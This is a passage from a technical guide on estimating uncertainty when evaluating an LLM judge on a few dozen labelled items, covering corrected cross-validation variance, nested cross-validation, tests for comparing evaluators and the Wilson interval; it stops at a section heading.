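Many researchers split their data at random many times, fit and test on each split, and average the results. Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, analysed this design. Suppose there are *J* splits, each with *n*₁ fitting items and *n*₂ test items. Let *v* be the variance of one split's average score and *ρ* the correlation between the averages of two splits. The variance of the overall average is

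$$v\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{J}\right)$$

As *J* grows, the second term vanishes and *vρ* remains. Adding splits does not remove *vρ*, because all the splits draw on the same items.

The sample variance *S*² of the *J* split averages is on average *v*(1 − *ρ*), so the correct variance estimate would be *S*² multiplied by 1/*J* + *ρ*/(1 − *ρ*). The trouble is that *ρ* is unknown. Nadeau and Bengio approximate it by pretending that a score depends only on the test item and the number of fitting items, whichever items those are. Two splits are then correlated only because their test sets overlap, and the correlation equals the test fraction, *n*₂/(*n*₁ + *n*₂). Substituting this gives

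$$\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{n_2}{n_1}\right)S^2$$

If the 40 items are randomly split 100 times into 32 and 8, the true accuracy is 75%, and the approximation holds exactly, the split averages have a standard deviation of about 13.7 points. Dividing that by √100, as if the splits were independent, gives a standard error of 1.4 points, which is far too small for 40 labels. The corrected formula gives 7.0 points. With unlimited splits, it gives 6.8 points, exactly the standard error of a fixed evaluator on 40 items.

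The correction, which is also the basis of the corrected resampled t-test, therefore stops repeated splitting from making a small dataset look large. It does not account for the variation that comes from refitting on a different dataset. If the covariances in the earlier example were right, the true figure would be closer to 8 points.

Nadeau and Bengio also propose a cautious alternative, which splits the data into two halves, runs the whole procedure on each and compares the results. The halves are independent, so they supply the second dataset that a single run lacks. The drawback is that each half estimates the variance for a much smaller fitting set. With 40 items and test sets of 8, each model would be fitted to only 12 items. Nadeau and Bengio conjecture that smaller fitting sets generally give a larger variance, which would make the estimate too large.

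### Limit theorems and the conditions they need

Under a central limit theorem, an average becomes approximately normal as the sample grows, which justifies the "plus or minus 1.96 standard errors" interval. Bayle, Janson and colleagues (2020) proved such theorems for k-fold cross-validation, including leave-one-out, in *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error*. Their target is the average true error of the *k* fitted versions. This makes the problem easier, because if all five pass marks are poor, the target error is high too, so the poor pass marks no longer count as an error of the estimate.

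The resulting interval is almost the textbook one, since it uses the spread of the held-out scores as if they were independent. For the judge's 75%, it runs from about 62% to 88%. For the interval to be right in the limit of large datasets, the fitting method has to be stable. Replacing one of the items a version was fitted on with a fresh item and refitting changes the loss on a new case. The mean square of that change, after subtracting any change in the version's average loss, must shrink faster than *σ*²/*n*. With a fixed number of folds, a weaker condition is enough, which is roughly that the versions' pattern of successes and failures converges as the data grow. Bayle and colleagues list nearest-neighbour methods, decision trees and several other common methods as stable in the required sense.

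If one of ten candidate pass marks is truly the best, choosing among them should meet this condition once there are enough items, because the method will then always find the best mark and replacing one item won't change the choice. With 40 items, the choice is much less stable. The power calculations showed that detecting a 5-point gap between two evaluators can take more than 900 items, so pass marks that perform within a few points of each other are practically tied on the 32 items used to choose between them. Replacing one item can then switch the choice and change the verdict on every output between the two marks. The theorem gives no estimate of how far off the interval may be then.

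Bates and colleagues also note that stability may fail on small samples. In their simulation with 90 observations and 1,000 features, the ordinary 90% interval missed the true error 31% of the time. Bounds that hold at every sample size tend to be too loose to use. When Bayle and colleagues computed such a bound for a regression method, its narrowest interval was 91 times wider than the widest interval from their own theorem.

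A developer deploys the evaluator fitted on all the data, which none of the five rounds tested. *Is Cross-Validation the Gold Standard to Evaluate Model Performance?* (Iyengar, Lam and Wang, 2024) studies how well the usual intervals cover that model's error. If the model's distance from its best possible form shrinks faster than *n*<sup>−1/4</sup>, k-fold intervals are valid in the limit. If it shrinks more slowly, they cover the error less often than their stated rate, however large the sample, because the models fitted on less data are noticeably worse than the final one. Leave-one-out intervals remain valid even then.

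A model with a fixed number of parameters learns fast enough for k-fold intervals to be valid, but methods that label a new case by looking up similar labelled cases may not. In a worst-case example with only four input features, k-fold intervals for nearest-neighbour prediction fail regardless of the number of neighbours. Iyengar and colleagues also find that, in the limit of large samples, testing a model on the data it was fitted to does no worse than k-fold cross-validation. This does not justify skipping held-out testing on 40 items, because the result concerns large samples and its assumptions exclude right-or-wrong scoring.

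### Comparing two fitted evaluators

The variance formula and the impossibility proof also apply to the difference between two fitted evaluators, with *e*<sub>i</sub> as the difference between their scores on item *i*. The stability condition is harder to meet in this case, because *σ*² is now the variance of that difference and shrinks as the evaluators become more alike.

Suppose two judges share a language model and a prompt, but their developers use slightly different rules for choosing the pass mark. The judges disagree only on outputs that fall between the two pass marks. Each judge's accuracy may be fairly stable, since both get most items right whichever mark they use. But the difference between their accuracies comes entirely from those borderline outputs, and moving either pass mark by one can double that difference or eliminate it. A comparison between two evaluators can therefore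 be unstable even when each is stable on its own. Bayle and co-workers returned to the instability of such comparisons in 2025.

However, Bates and colleagues cite earlier work showing that comparing two models is, in some sense, easier than estimating the error of one. The two points probably apply to different cases. Pairing removes the noise that two evaluators share, which helps when they differ substantially. When they barely differ, what remains may be mostly chance variation from fitting. A sample of 40 items can't show which case applies.

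### How refitting adds to the variance

The most complete account so far is that of O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*. They start from the fact that each item plays two roles. It contributes its own score when held out, and it affects the scores of other items through the versions it helps to fit. Let *σ*<sub>V</sub>² be the variance of an item's effect in the first role, *σ*<sub>T</sub>² the variance of its effect in the second and *c* the covariance between the two. To a first approximation, the variance of the k-fold average is

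$$\frac{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_T^2 + 2c}{n}$$

The textbook standard error accounts for only the *σ*<sub>V</sub>²/*n* part of the variance. The rest comes from refitting and corresponds to the covariances of Bengio and Grandvalet. These covariances shrink in proportion to 1/*n*, as the textbook part does, so collecting more items doesn't necessarily fix the underestimate. If the covariances are 0.002 with 40 items, they would be about 0.0002 with 400, and the textbook standard error would be too small by the same proportion at both sizes.

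However, the refitting terms vanish as the sample grows if the fitting method minimises the same smooth loss that the developer reports. The loss curve is flat near its minimum, so small errors in the fit hardly affect performance. The Nadeau–Bengio correction is also exact in the limit under those conditions, but otherwise it can be too large or too small. If a judge is tuned on one measure and reported on another, the refitting terms need not vanish. In a simulation where O'Connell and Speiser scored predicted probabilities by their squared distance from the outcome, these terms made up 45% of the leading variance.

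The variance of a k-fold cross-validation estimate comes partly from sampling the items and partly from assigning them to folds at random. Repeating five-fold cross-validation with new shuffles and averaging the results reduces only the second part. If 20 shuffles of the same 40 items give accuracies between 72% and 78%, that spread comes only from the fold assignment, and the uncertainty about accuracy on new items may be several times larger.

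Their full formula is exact at every sample size, but it contains constants that depend on the unknown population, and they leave practical estimators to future work. The smallest sample in their main simulations had 250 observations. For samples of 250 to 1,000, the first approximation alone was off by as much as 23%, and it is likely to be even less accurate for 40 observations.

### Leave-one-out, ten folds or five

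More folds mean larger fitting sets and less bias. Suppose that a judge fitted on 40 items is 2 points less accurate than one fitted on unlimited data, and that this gap is inversely proportional to the number of items. With 32 items the gap is 2.5 points, so five-fold cross-validation understates the accuracy of the judge fitted on all 40 by half a point on average. Leave-one-out understates it by about 0.05 points. Both biases are small compared with a standard error of 7 or 8 points.

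| | 5 folds | 10 folds | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items used to fit each version | 32 | 36 | 39 |
| Fitting items that two versions share | 24 | 32 | 38 |
| Understatement of accuracy in the example (points) | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Extra variance when predicting an average | 4% | 2% | 0 |
| Standard error for the majority-label rule (points) | 11.0 | 12.1 | 19.4 |

O'Connell and Speiser dispute the common view that leave-one-out has a high variance because its fitting sets are nearly identical. Each item has the same total weight in fitting and in testing whatever the number of folds, so the leading term of the variance doesn't depend on that number. Leave-one-out also involves no random assignment of items to folds, and it has the smallest variance of any k-fold scheme provided that the sampling variance doesn't rise with the size of the fitting set. In the simplest case, the data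 are normally distributed, the mean of the fitting set is used to predict new values, and the error is squared. Their formula then gives five folds about 4% more variance than leave-one-out on 40 items, and ten folds about 2% more.

The proviso matters for small sets with right-or-wrong scores. If half the outputs in a population are acceptable, an evaluator that ignores the output and always gives the more common label among its fitting items has a true accuracy of 50%. When 40 items divide 20–20, its leave-one-out accuracy is 0%, because removing an acceptable item leaves a majority of unacceptable ones, and vice versa. When they divide 21–19, it is 52.5%. The leave-one-out estimate averages exactly 50% over many datasets, but its standard error is 19.4 points. With ties settled by a coin toss, the standard error is 11.0 points for five folds and 12.1 for ten, so the variance here increases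 with the size of the fitting set.

Real judges are seldom this bad, but two pass marks that perform almost equally well produce a milder form of the same effect. Holding out an item that favours one mark tips the choice to the other, which is then wrong on that item. Using five or ten folds reduces the effect but adds a little bias. If the judge's marks are already on file, trying all three schemes takes almost no extra work, whereas 40 rounds are laborious if the prompt has to be rewritten for every fold. A developer should also record which pass mark each round chose, although this doesn't always reveal the problem. In the 20–20 case the 40 rounds would split evenly between the two labels, an obvious warning, but in the 21–19 case all 40 would choose the same label and give no warning.

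## Experiments on cross-validation error bars and tests

A developer can't tell from a single cross-validation run how far off the usual standard error is, but researchers can measure this by experiment. Some simulate a population, so they know every evaluator's true accuracy. Others draw small samples from a large labelled dataset and use the rest to approximate the true accuracy. In both cases, they run cross-validation on many small samples and measure the method's coverage, which is the share of the resulting intervals that contain the true value. A 95% interval with 80% coverage misses the true value four times as often as it should.

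### Error bars from the spread across folds

Brain scans are expensive, so neuroscientists who train classifiers to read a diagnosis or a mental state from them often have small samples. *Cross-validation failure* (Varoquaux, 2017) found a median sample of 89 across 642 such studies. To see how well cross-validation works at that size, Varoquaux simulated two overlapping groups of cases, with the overlap set so that a linear classifier would be right about 75% of the time. Each run cross-validated the classifier on a small sample and then measured its accuracy on 10,000 new cases. Varoquaux did this 1,000 times, using both leave-one-out and 50 random splits that each held out 20% of the sample.

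The table compares two error bars, both in plus or minus percentage points. The first applies the usual formula to the spread of scores across folds or splits. The second is the range that contained 90% of the actual errors.

| Items | Leave-one-out, usual formula | Leave-one-out, actual | 50 splits, usual formula | 50 splits, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±13.8 | ±18.9 | ±3.4 | ±15.3 |
| 100 | ±7.4 | ±10.3 | ±2.0 | ±8.1 |
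| 300 | ±4.1 | ±5.9 | ±1.1 | ±4.1 |
| 1,000 | ±2.2 | ±2.9 | ±0.6 | ±2.1 |

The usual formula gave error bars that were too small in every case. Overall, they were 0.73 times the correct size for leave-one-out but only 0.26 times for the random splits, where the formula treats each of the 50 splits as if it supplied new items. Nadeau and Bengio's approximation, which assumes a correlation of 0.2 between two such splits, predicts 0.27. The random splits nevertheless gave more accurate estimates than leave-one-out.

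Cross-validation errors shrink roughly with the square root of the sample size, so at 40 items their actual range would be about 13 points either way for random splits and 16 for leave-one-out. For a fixed evaluator with 75% accuracy, it would be about 11, so most of the error comes from having few test items and the rest from fitting. Varoquaux checked this with a classifier built from the true distributions, which learned nothing from the sample. Its cross-validation errors were much the same as those of the fitted classifier.

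Errors on real data were at least as large. In an earlier study of brain scans, Varoquaux and colleagues cross-validated on half of each dataset and compared the result with accuracy on the other half. The middle 90% of the differences extended at least 10 points either way. Part of this spread is noise in the comparison half, and part arises because scans from the same person resemble each other. In a public competition to diagnose schizophrenia, the organisers scored each entry on 30 subjects and again on 28 others, and the two scores differed by around 15 points either way. As a rule of thumb for binary classification, Varoquaux suggests allowing 15 points either way with 30 items and 10 points with 100.

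### Nested cross-validation for error bars

Bates and colleagues looked for a confidence interval that accounts for the dependence between folds. In their simulation with 90 observations and 1,000 features, the ordinary 90% interval missed the true error 31% of the time. The usual formula understated the variance by a factor of 2.65, so the intervals needed to be about 1.6 times as wide.

Their remedy is a cross-validation inside a cross-validation. For the judge with 40 items and five folds, it goes like this:

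1. Deal the shuffled items into five folds of 8 and set one fold aside.
2. Run an ordinary four-fold cross-validation on the other 32 items. Its average is the inner estimate.
3. Choose a pass mark from all 32 items, apply it to the 8 items set aside, and record the accuracy.
4. Square the gap between this accuracy and the inner estimate. Also compute the sampling variance of an average of 8 scores, which is the variance of the 8 scores divided by 8.
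5. Do the same with each of the other folds set aside, then reshuffle and repeat many times.
6. Average the squared gaps and subtract the average sampling variance. The result estimates the mean squared error of the inner estimate.
7. Multiply by 4/5, because the developer has 40 items and the inner runs used 32. The square root is the standard error.

The subtraction works because the 8 items set aside were not used in steps 1 and 2 or in choosing the pass mark. The judge's accuracy on them equals that version's true accuracy plus sampling noise that is unrelated to the error of the inner estimate. The average squared gap is therefore the inner estimate's average squared error plus the variance of the noise, which step 4 gives.

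With 40 items and an accuracy of 75%, the noise is 0.1875/8 = 0.023, much larger than the inner estimate's own variance of 0.1875/32 = 0.006 or a little more. The developer therefore has to estimate a small quantity by subtracting one large, uncertain number from another. To guard against implausible answers, Bates and colleagues keep the standard error between the ordinary one and √*k* times that, where *k* is the number of folds. For the judge, these limits are 6.8 and 15.3 points.

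The experiments used ten folds and 200 shuffles. The table shows how often the intervals missed the final model's true error. They should miss it 10% of the time. In the last two rows, the small samples come from large real datasets, and the remaining data provide an estimate of the true error.

| Task | Items | Ordinary interval missed | Nested interval missed | Width of nested relative to ordinary |
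|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, 20 features, hard | 100 | 18% | 8% | 1.23 |
| Classification, 20 features, easier | 100 | 14% | 5% | 1.47 |
| Classification, 1,000 features | 90 | 28% | 13% | 1.53 |
| Prediction of a number, 500 features | 50 | 22% | 12% | 1.27 |
| Crop type from radar, real data | 50 | 14% | 8% | 1.21 |
| Crime rates of communities, real data | 50 | 24% | 14% | 2.82 |

Nested intervals came much closer to the nominal rate, though at 50 items they still missed too often in two of the three tasks. Holding out a single test set was not a good alternative. With 50 items from the real datasets, holding out a fifth left only 10 to test on, and the resulting intervals missed the final model's error about 35% of the time, despite being nearly twice as wide as the ordinary ones.

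This takes about 1,000 times as many model fits as ordinary cross-validation. That is feasible if the judge's scores are already saved and each fit only picks a pass mark, but not if each fit requires someone to rewrite a prompt by hand.

### Coverage on large collections of datasets

Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, ran a similar check on far more data, using yes-or-no classification datasets with at least 100 rows and a median of about 1,900. For each dataset, Roth withheld half of the rows, ran five-fold cross-validation on the rest, and computed the usual 95% interval from the spread of the five fold scores. The score was AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Across about 1,800 datasets and three types of classifier, only 55% of the intervals contained the AUC measured on the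 withheld half.

The true shortfall is probably smaller, because the withheld half is itself a sample, about as noisy as the half used for cross-validation. The usual interval also multiplies the standard error by 1.96, which is too small when the standard error is estimated from five scores. Even if the fold scores were independent and normally distributed, this interval would contain the withheld AUC only about 76% of the time. The correct multiplier for five scores, 2.78, would raise this to 88%, but Roth measured 70% with it. The remaining gaps of roughly 20 points are presumably due mainly to dependence between the folds.

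Roth then compared six kinds of interval, using three rounds of five-fold cross-validation per dataset. The ordinary interval contained the withheld AUC 61% of the time for logistic regression and 57% for decision trees. The Nadeau–Bengio correction raised both to about 76%. The bootstrap, which reruns the cross-validation on resampled copies of the data, reached only 22% for decision trees. An interval that uses the standard deviation of the fold scores without dividing it by √5 did best, at about 87%, but it is too wide to be much use on a small dataset. For the judge with fold scores of 87.5%, 75%, 50%, 87.5% and 75%, it extends 30 points either side of the mean, from 45% to beyond 100%.

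*Constructing Confidence Intervals for "the" Generalization Error*, by Schulz-Kümpel, Fischer and colleagues (2024), compares a broader range of methods on fewer datasets. It tests 13 kinds of interval on 19 prediction problems, 18 of which the researchers created for the purpose, with seven learning methods and eight ways of scoring. It leaves out AUC because AUC can't be computed item by item. The interval of Bayle and co-workers, which uses the spread of the individual held-out scores, was one of the methods that did well. It suits a judge with right-or-wrong scores better than Roth's ordinary interval because it calculates the spread from 40 numbers rather than five.

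Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues also found that researchers often propose an interval without saying whether it is for the error of the final model or the average error of models fitted to datasets of that size. The difference between the two errors is often negligible for methods that learn quickly, but it can be substantial for flexible methods with many features.

### Choosing a prompt or pass mark on the test folds

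Everything so far assumes that the developer made each choice without looking at the test fold. A developer might instead write ten prompts, run all ten on the 40 items, and report the best score. In the earlier example, the best of three evaluators, each with a true accuracy of 70%, scored about 76% on average. The best of ten such prompts would average about 81%, or less if the prompts tend to fail on the same items.

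Choosing a pass mark has a milder effect. Suppose two marks are each right on 70% of new cases and disagree on 20% of outputs. If the developer uses whichever mark scores higher over all 40 items, the reported accuracy averages about 73%. If they pick the better mark separately for each fold of 8, the average is about 76%, because scores on smaller folds vary more by chance. Both figures rise when there are more marks to choose from.

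Roth measured the effect of selecting on test scores in real datasets by comparing the best-scoring of ten classifier settings with one picked at random. Over the whole collection, selection raised AUC by 0.040 on average and inflated the score in 92% of datasets. The gain was 0.115 on samples of 50 rows, 0.068 at 200, and 0.039 at 10,000. Part of the gain is real, because some settings are better than others. Roth estimates that noise accounts for about 95% of the gain at 50 rows and only 10% at 10,000. This estimate assumes that noise alone produces the gain from running one method with ten random seeds and reporting the best run. That gain was 0.137 at 50 rows and nearly zero at 10,000.

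By contrast, rescaling the inputs using all the data, including the test items, changed AUC by no more than 0.005, even at 50 rows. Rescaling does not use the labels, which probably explains much of the difference.

Small samples also give a researcher more extreme results to choose from. Varoquaux took brain scans of one person viewing faces and places, and inverted the labels in half of the sessions so that no classifier should beat 50%. Almost 50 standard ways of analysing the scans gave scores between 44% and 52% with all 12 sessions. The highest score was 57% with six sessions and 71% with four. A researcher who tried them all on four sessions and published the best would have reported a strong effect that didn't exist.

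The standard protection is also called nested cross-validation, but it serves a different purpose from the scheme of Bates and colleagues. In each of the five rounds, the developer sets 8 items aside and compares the candidate prompts or pass marks using only the other 32, usually by cross-validation within them. The developer then tests the winner once on the 8 items. The inner loop therefore makes the choice, and the outer loop scores it on items that played no part in it. In the example of the ten equal prompts, the reported accuracy would average 70%. In the scheme of Bates and colleagues, the inner loop instead produces an accuracy estimate, and the outer items show how far off such estimates tend to be.

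A developer who wants both a trustworthy score and a trustworthy error bar has to treat the choice of prompt as part of the fitting and, as in ordinary cross-validation, start afresh in every round. With 40 items, the outer split leaves 32, each fit in the inner loop uses 24, and each comparison of prompts uses 18 if the developer splits those 24 into four folds. The prompt chosen from so few items will often differ from round to round, so the final score describes the procedure for choosing a prompt rather than any one prompt.

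### Tests for comparing two fitted evaluators

Suppose A and B are both fitted judges and the developer has the difference in their accuracy on each of the five folds. The simplest test is a paired t-test, which divides the average difference by its standard error, computed from the spread of the five differences.

Suppose A leads by one item in four of the folds and ties in the fifth. The average lead is 10 points, with a standard deviation of 5.6 and a standard error of 5.6/√5 = 2.5 points. A t-test on the five differences gives t = 4.0 and p = 0.016. Yet these fold results could come from the same 40 items as the running example, where A alone was right on 8 items and B alone on 4. The test on those discordant items gave p = 0.39. The t-test result is significant because A's lead happens to fall evenly across the folds. With the same verdicts, about one shuffle in 27 would spread the lead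 this evenly, so a developer who tried a few dozen shuffles would probably find one.

*Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms* (Dietterich, 1998) measured how often such tests give wrong results. Dietterich simulated two learning algorithms with equal overall error rates, each of which did better on a different half of the population, so any test set with more items from one half would seem to favour one algorithm. He counted how often each of five tests declared a difference, then repeated the experiment with real learning algorithms.

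Dietterich said nobody should use the t-test over many random splits or the test that compares the two accuracies as though they came from separate sets of items, because their false-positive rates were too high in some situations. The t-test over ten folds had a somewhat high false-positive rate but was the most powerful test. McNemar's test, a version of the test on discordant items applied to a single held-out set, had a low false-positive rate and less power.

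Dietterich investigated why the t-test over folds sometimes gave very large values. The spread was slightly too small, but the larger problem was the average difference, which was occasionally far from the truth because the folds were correlated. He therefore devised the fifth test, called the 5×2 test, which uses the difference from only one fold in the numerator. The researcher splits the items into halves, fits both algorithms on one half, compares them on the other, then swaps the halves and computes a variance from the two differences. Repeating this five times, with the items shuffled each time, gives five variances. The test statistic is the first difference from the first shuffle divided by the square root of the average variance, and it has to exceed 2.57 for significance at the 5% level.

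The 5×2 test had an acceptable false-positive rate and slightly more power than McNemar's test. It does badly on 40 items, though, because each judge learns from only 20 and the numerator of the test statistic is a difference measured on only 20. At 30% discordance, that difference has a standard error of about 12 points, so A would have to lead by roughly 31 points for a significant result. McNemar's test with a third of the items held out does no better. An exact test needs at least six discordant items to reach significance, and the 13 test items would contain fewer than six in five cases out of six.

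Using the first difference is also arbitrary, since any of the other nine could have been used instead and could have given a different result. In *Combined 5 x 2 cv F Test*, Alpaydin (1999) found that the result could vary with factors that should not affect it, and proposed a version of the test that combines several of the statistics. In simulations, this version had a lower false-positive rate and more power than the original.

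The corrected resampled t-test, which Nadeau and Bengio derived from their variance estimate, keeps the average over all folds and widens its standard error. For *J* splits with *n*₁ fitting items and *n*₂ test items, the statistic is

$$t = \frac{\bar d}{S\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{J} + \dfrac{n_2}{n_1}}}$$

where *d̄* is the average difference and *S* the standard deviation of the *J* differences. The ordinary test has only 1/*J* under the root, so the correction multiplies the standard error by √(1 + *J* *n*₂/*n*₁).

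With five folds of 8 items, *n*₂/*n*₁ is 8/32, and the correction multiplies the standard error by √(1 + 5/4) = 1.5. In the example of A's even lead, the standard error rises from 2.5 to 3.75 points, the statistic falls from 4.0 to 2.67, and p rises from 0.016 to 0.056. Ten repeats of ten-fold cross-validation give 100 differences, each from 4 test items and 36 fitting items, and the factor is √(1 + 100/9), or about 3.5. Without the correction, a developer could make almost any small difference significant by adding repeats.

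The correction is approximate, and theory shows it can be too small or too large. It also relies on a spread estimated from five numbers, which is why the example with the even lead still comes close to significance. The nested scheme of Bates and colleagues might eventually give a better comparison, but they tested it only on the error of a single model and left differences between models to future work.

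### How much repeated splitting helps

Under the Nadeau–Bengio approximation for the variance of repeated random splits, extra splits should soon stop helping. If each split tests on 20% of the items, five splits already bring the variance to within a factor of two of the lowest value that any number of splits could reach. This is the usual argument for stopping at five, when each item has been in the test set once.

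Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026) tested that expectation in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*. They express the benefit as a sample gain, the factor by which a single test set would have to grow to match the precision of the repeated splits. In a simulated task with 1,000 fitting items, 200 random splits gave a gain of about 5 for ridge regression, a simple and stable linear method. The gain was 10 for a small neural network and 15 for a method that draws new random features at every fit. On real tissue images and customer reviews, 20 splits gave gains of up to about 11.

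When the test fraction is 20%, the older formula caps the gain at 5, because the effective test set can grow from a fifth of the items to at most all of them. It predicts a gain of 4.2 with 20 splits and 4.9 with 200. Eve and colleagues measured 4.1 and 4.8 for ridge regression. The formula therefore holds for stable methods, and the surprising results all come from unstable ones.

A gain of 15 sounds impossible at first. For a test set of 8 items out of 40, it would mean the precision of 120 items. The explanation is the same as for running an LLM judge several times. When different versions of an evaluator get different items wrong, testing many versions on one item replaces a single right-or-wrong score with the share of versions that got it right, and this share is less noisy. Eve and colleagues predict the gain from *K* splits with a quantity they call redundancy, written *ω*:

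$$G \approx \frac{K}{1 + (K-1)\,\omega}$$

Redundancy, *ω*, is the correlation between two versions' errors on the same items, multiplied by the test fraction. If all versions make the same errors, *ω* is 0.2 and the gain can't exceed 5. A correlation of about 0.3 would produce the gain of 15. A developer can estimate *ω* after three to five splits and stop if it is high.

An LLM judge with a fitted pass mark varies little between splits. Its fitted versions disagree only on outputs that score between their pass marks, so their errors are highly correlated, and repeating the splits adds little beyond testing every item once. A judge could vary much more if its developer picks new worked examples for the prompt in each round, and repeated splitting would then help more.

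The gain measures only part of the uncertainty. Eve and colleagues compare each version's test score with that same version's true accuracy, which they get from a large set of extra data, so differences in quality between versions cancel out. The gain therefore leaves out the risk that another sample of 40 items would have led to a worse prompt, which matters to a researcher who wants to know how well the method works on new data. For this reason, a gain of 15 doesn't justify dividing the width of a confidence interval by √15. Eve and colleagues also find that, at their sample sizes, more splits did not help a significance test within a single cross-validation run. Such a test detected real differences much less often than the averaged scores ranked the methods correctly.

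Repeated splitting can also change which method appears better. On the review data, XLM-RoBERTa beat BERT in most single splits, but it sometimes failed badly, so its average score was slightly lower. A single split matched the ranking by average score 24% of the time, and 20 splits matched it 56% of the time. A developer who fits a judge once might prefer the method that usually wins, but the occasional failures still matter.

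Most of these experiments used far more than a few dozen labels. Eve and colleagues used 5 to 100 labels, but only in simulation. For every method they tried, the gain was still rising at 20 splits, where it was 1.1 to 2.0 times the gain at five splits. Gains were lower at the smallest sizes because each item has more influence on the versions that other items test. Below about 20 labels, the redundancy estimate also becomes unreliable, since two test sets of four items have hardly any items in common.

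### From simulated data to a judge

Simulations let researchers count how often an interval misses the known true value, which a developer with one labelled set cannot do. But the counts apply only to the kind of data simulated. In two experiments by Bates and colleagues, the ordinary interval missed the true value 14% and 31% of the time, instead of the nominal 10%. Much of the difference between the two results comes from the number of features and how hard the model is to fit. Repeating such experiments on real data avoids relying on a simulated population, but it takes thousands of labels to establish the true value, so these experiments rarely cover fields where experts are expensive.

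None of these experiments tuned an LLM judge's pass mark or prompt. A single pass mark is much less flexible than a regression with 1,000 features, so its error bars are probably closer to those of a fixed evaluator. Prompt rewriting is harder to compare with either, because it has no countable set of features.

A developer can get a better idea of how reliable the intervals are by simulating their own case. If the judge has already marked a few thousand unlabelled outputs, the developer can use the 40 labelled items to guess how likely an output is to be acceptable at each mark, then give every output an invented label drawn with that probability. The true accuracy is now known, so running the whole fitting and cross-validation procedure on random sets of 40 of these outputs shows how often its intervals contain it. The result depends on the guessed probabilities, so it is worth trying several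 sets of them, including some in which two pass marks are nearly tied.

In a permutation test, the developer shuffles the gold labels among the 40 items, reruns the entire procedure, including any choice of pass mark, and repeats this many times. If scores on shuffled labels are often as high as the real one, the judge may be no better than chance. Varoquaux notes that permutation tests give good statistical control. They can show that a judge is better than chance, but they don't give a confidence interval for its accuracy, and a developer who tuned the prompt by hand would have to retune it for every shuffle.

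## Simulations of intervals and tests for fixed evaluators

Fixed evaluators are much easier to simulate than fitted ones because researchers don't have to refit anything. They choose a true accuracy and mark each simulated item right with that probability, and otherwise wrong. They can repeat this many thousands of times and compare a dozen methods on the same data.

### Where the textbook interval fails

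Miller recommended the textbook interval and illustrated it on benchmarks with thousands of questions, such as DROP. Bowyer and colleagues agree that it works well at that size. To test it on smaller sets, they drew 100 true accuracies evenly between 0 and 100%. For each accuracy, they generated 200 sets of scores at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items). Even with 100 items, the 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, so it missed 1.5 times as often as it should, and it missed more often on smaller sets.

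Coverage differs greatly between weak and strong evaluators, which that average doesn't show. For a set of 40 items, we can calculate coverage exactly by listing every possible score and adding up the probabilities of those whose intervals contain the true accuracy. The last column gives the same calculation for the Wilson interval, which the next part explains.

| True accuracy | Coverage of textbook interval | Coverage of Wilson interval |
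|---|---|---|
| 75% | 94.5% | 95.8% |
| 90% | 91.4% | 94.3% |
| 98% | 55.3% | 95.4% |

An evaluator with a true accuracy of 98% gets all 40 items right 45% of the time. Its observed accuracy is then 100%, its estimated standard error is √(1 × 0/40) = 0, and the textbook interval runs from 100% to 100%. Similarly, if an evaluator gets every item wrong, the interval runs from 0% to 0%.

Bowyer and colleagues found such intervals in published results. In a 20-question test from the software company LangChain, models had to spell out strings by calling tools, one for each of the 26 letters. Some models had textbook intervals of zero width, and others had intervals that extended below 0% or above 100%. With 20 questions, the interval extends above 100% whenever a model gets one, two or three wrong. The same faults appeared on an AIME exam with 15 problems.

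The textbook interval is almost correct for an evaluator like A, which got 30 of 40 right. It goes wrong for evaluators that are right nearly every time, the ones a team most hopes to find.

### The Wilson interval

An interval that E. B. Wilson published in 1927 avoids zero widths by not putting the observed accuracy into the standard error. It contains every true accuracy *p* for which the observed accuracy lies within 1.96 standard errors of *p*, where the standard error is the one that *p* itself implies. Squaring that condition gives a quadratic equation in *p*, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval:

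$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here *p̂* is the observed accuracy and *z* is 1.96. For evaluator A, *p̂* is 0.75 and *z*²/2*n* is 3.84/80 = 0.048. The term after the plus-or-minus sign is 1.96 × √(0.00469 + 0.00060) = 0.143, and the denominator is 1.096. The interval therefore runs from (0.798 − 0.143)/1.096 to (0.798 + 0.143)/1.096, or about 60% to 86%. For B, with 26 of 40 right, the interval is 50% to 78%.

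The centre of A's interval is 73% rather than 75% because the formula pulls the estimate towards 50%. This pull is stronger for small sets and keeps the interval between 0% and 100%. For a perfect score on *n* items, the lower end of the interval is *n*/(*n* + *z*²), which is 91% for 40 items and 84% for 20.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend either Wilson's interval or a Bayesian interval that treats all true accuracies as equally likely before seeing the data. The Bayesian interval for A is within a point of Wilson's. They advise against the better-known Clopper–Pearson interval, which guarantees at least 95% coverage but is wider than necessary.

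Arawjo reached the same recommendation from harsher simulations, with sets of up to 100 items and 12 true pass rates between 2% and 98%, seven of them within 10 points of 0% or 100%. On sets of 15, the textbook interval contained the true rate 69% of the time and Wilson's 96%. When Arawjo instead drew small samples from real benchmark results and treated the score on the whole benchmark as the truth, the textbook interval contained it 85% of the time with 15 items and 91% with 30. These samples are probably closer to what most teams would have, and even with 30 items the interval missed about twice as often as it should.

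Accuracy is not always the score of interest. Suppose A's job is to flag unacceptable outputs, and on the 40 items it flags 12 correctly, flags 5 acceptable ones, misses 5 unacceptable ones and correctly passes 18. Developers often report the F1 score in such cases, which is twice the number of correct flags divided by that same number plus the number of mistakes: 24/34, or 71%. F1 is not an average over items, so the formulas above don't apply. Bowyer and colleagues give an approximate standard error,

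$$\mathrm{SE}(F_1) = \sqrt{\frac{F_1(1-F_1)(2-F_1)}{2\,TP + FP + FN}}$$

where *TP*, *FP* and *FN* count correct flags, false flags and misses. For A this is 8.9 points, compared with 6.8 for its accuracy, because the 18 items it correctly passed add nothing to F1. The approximation also fails on very small sets. The alternative they suggest adds one to each of the four counts, draws many sets of plausible true proportions from the resulting distribution, and takes the middle 95% of the F1 scores.

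### The Bonett–Price interval for a gap

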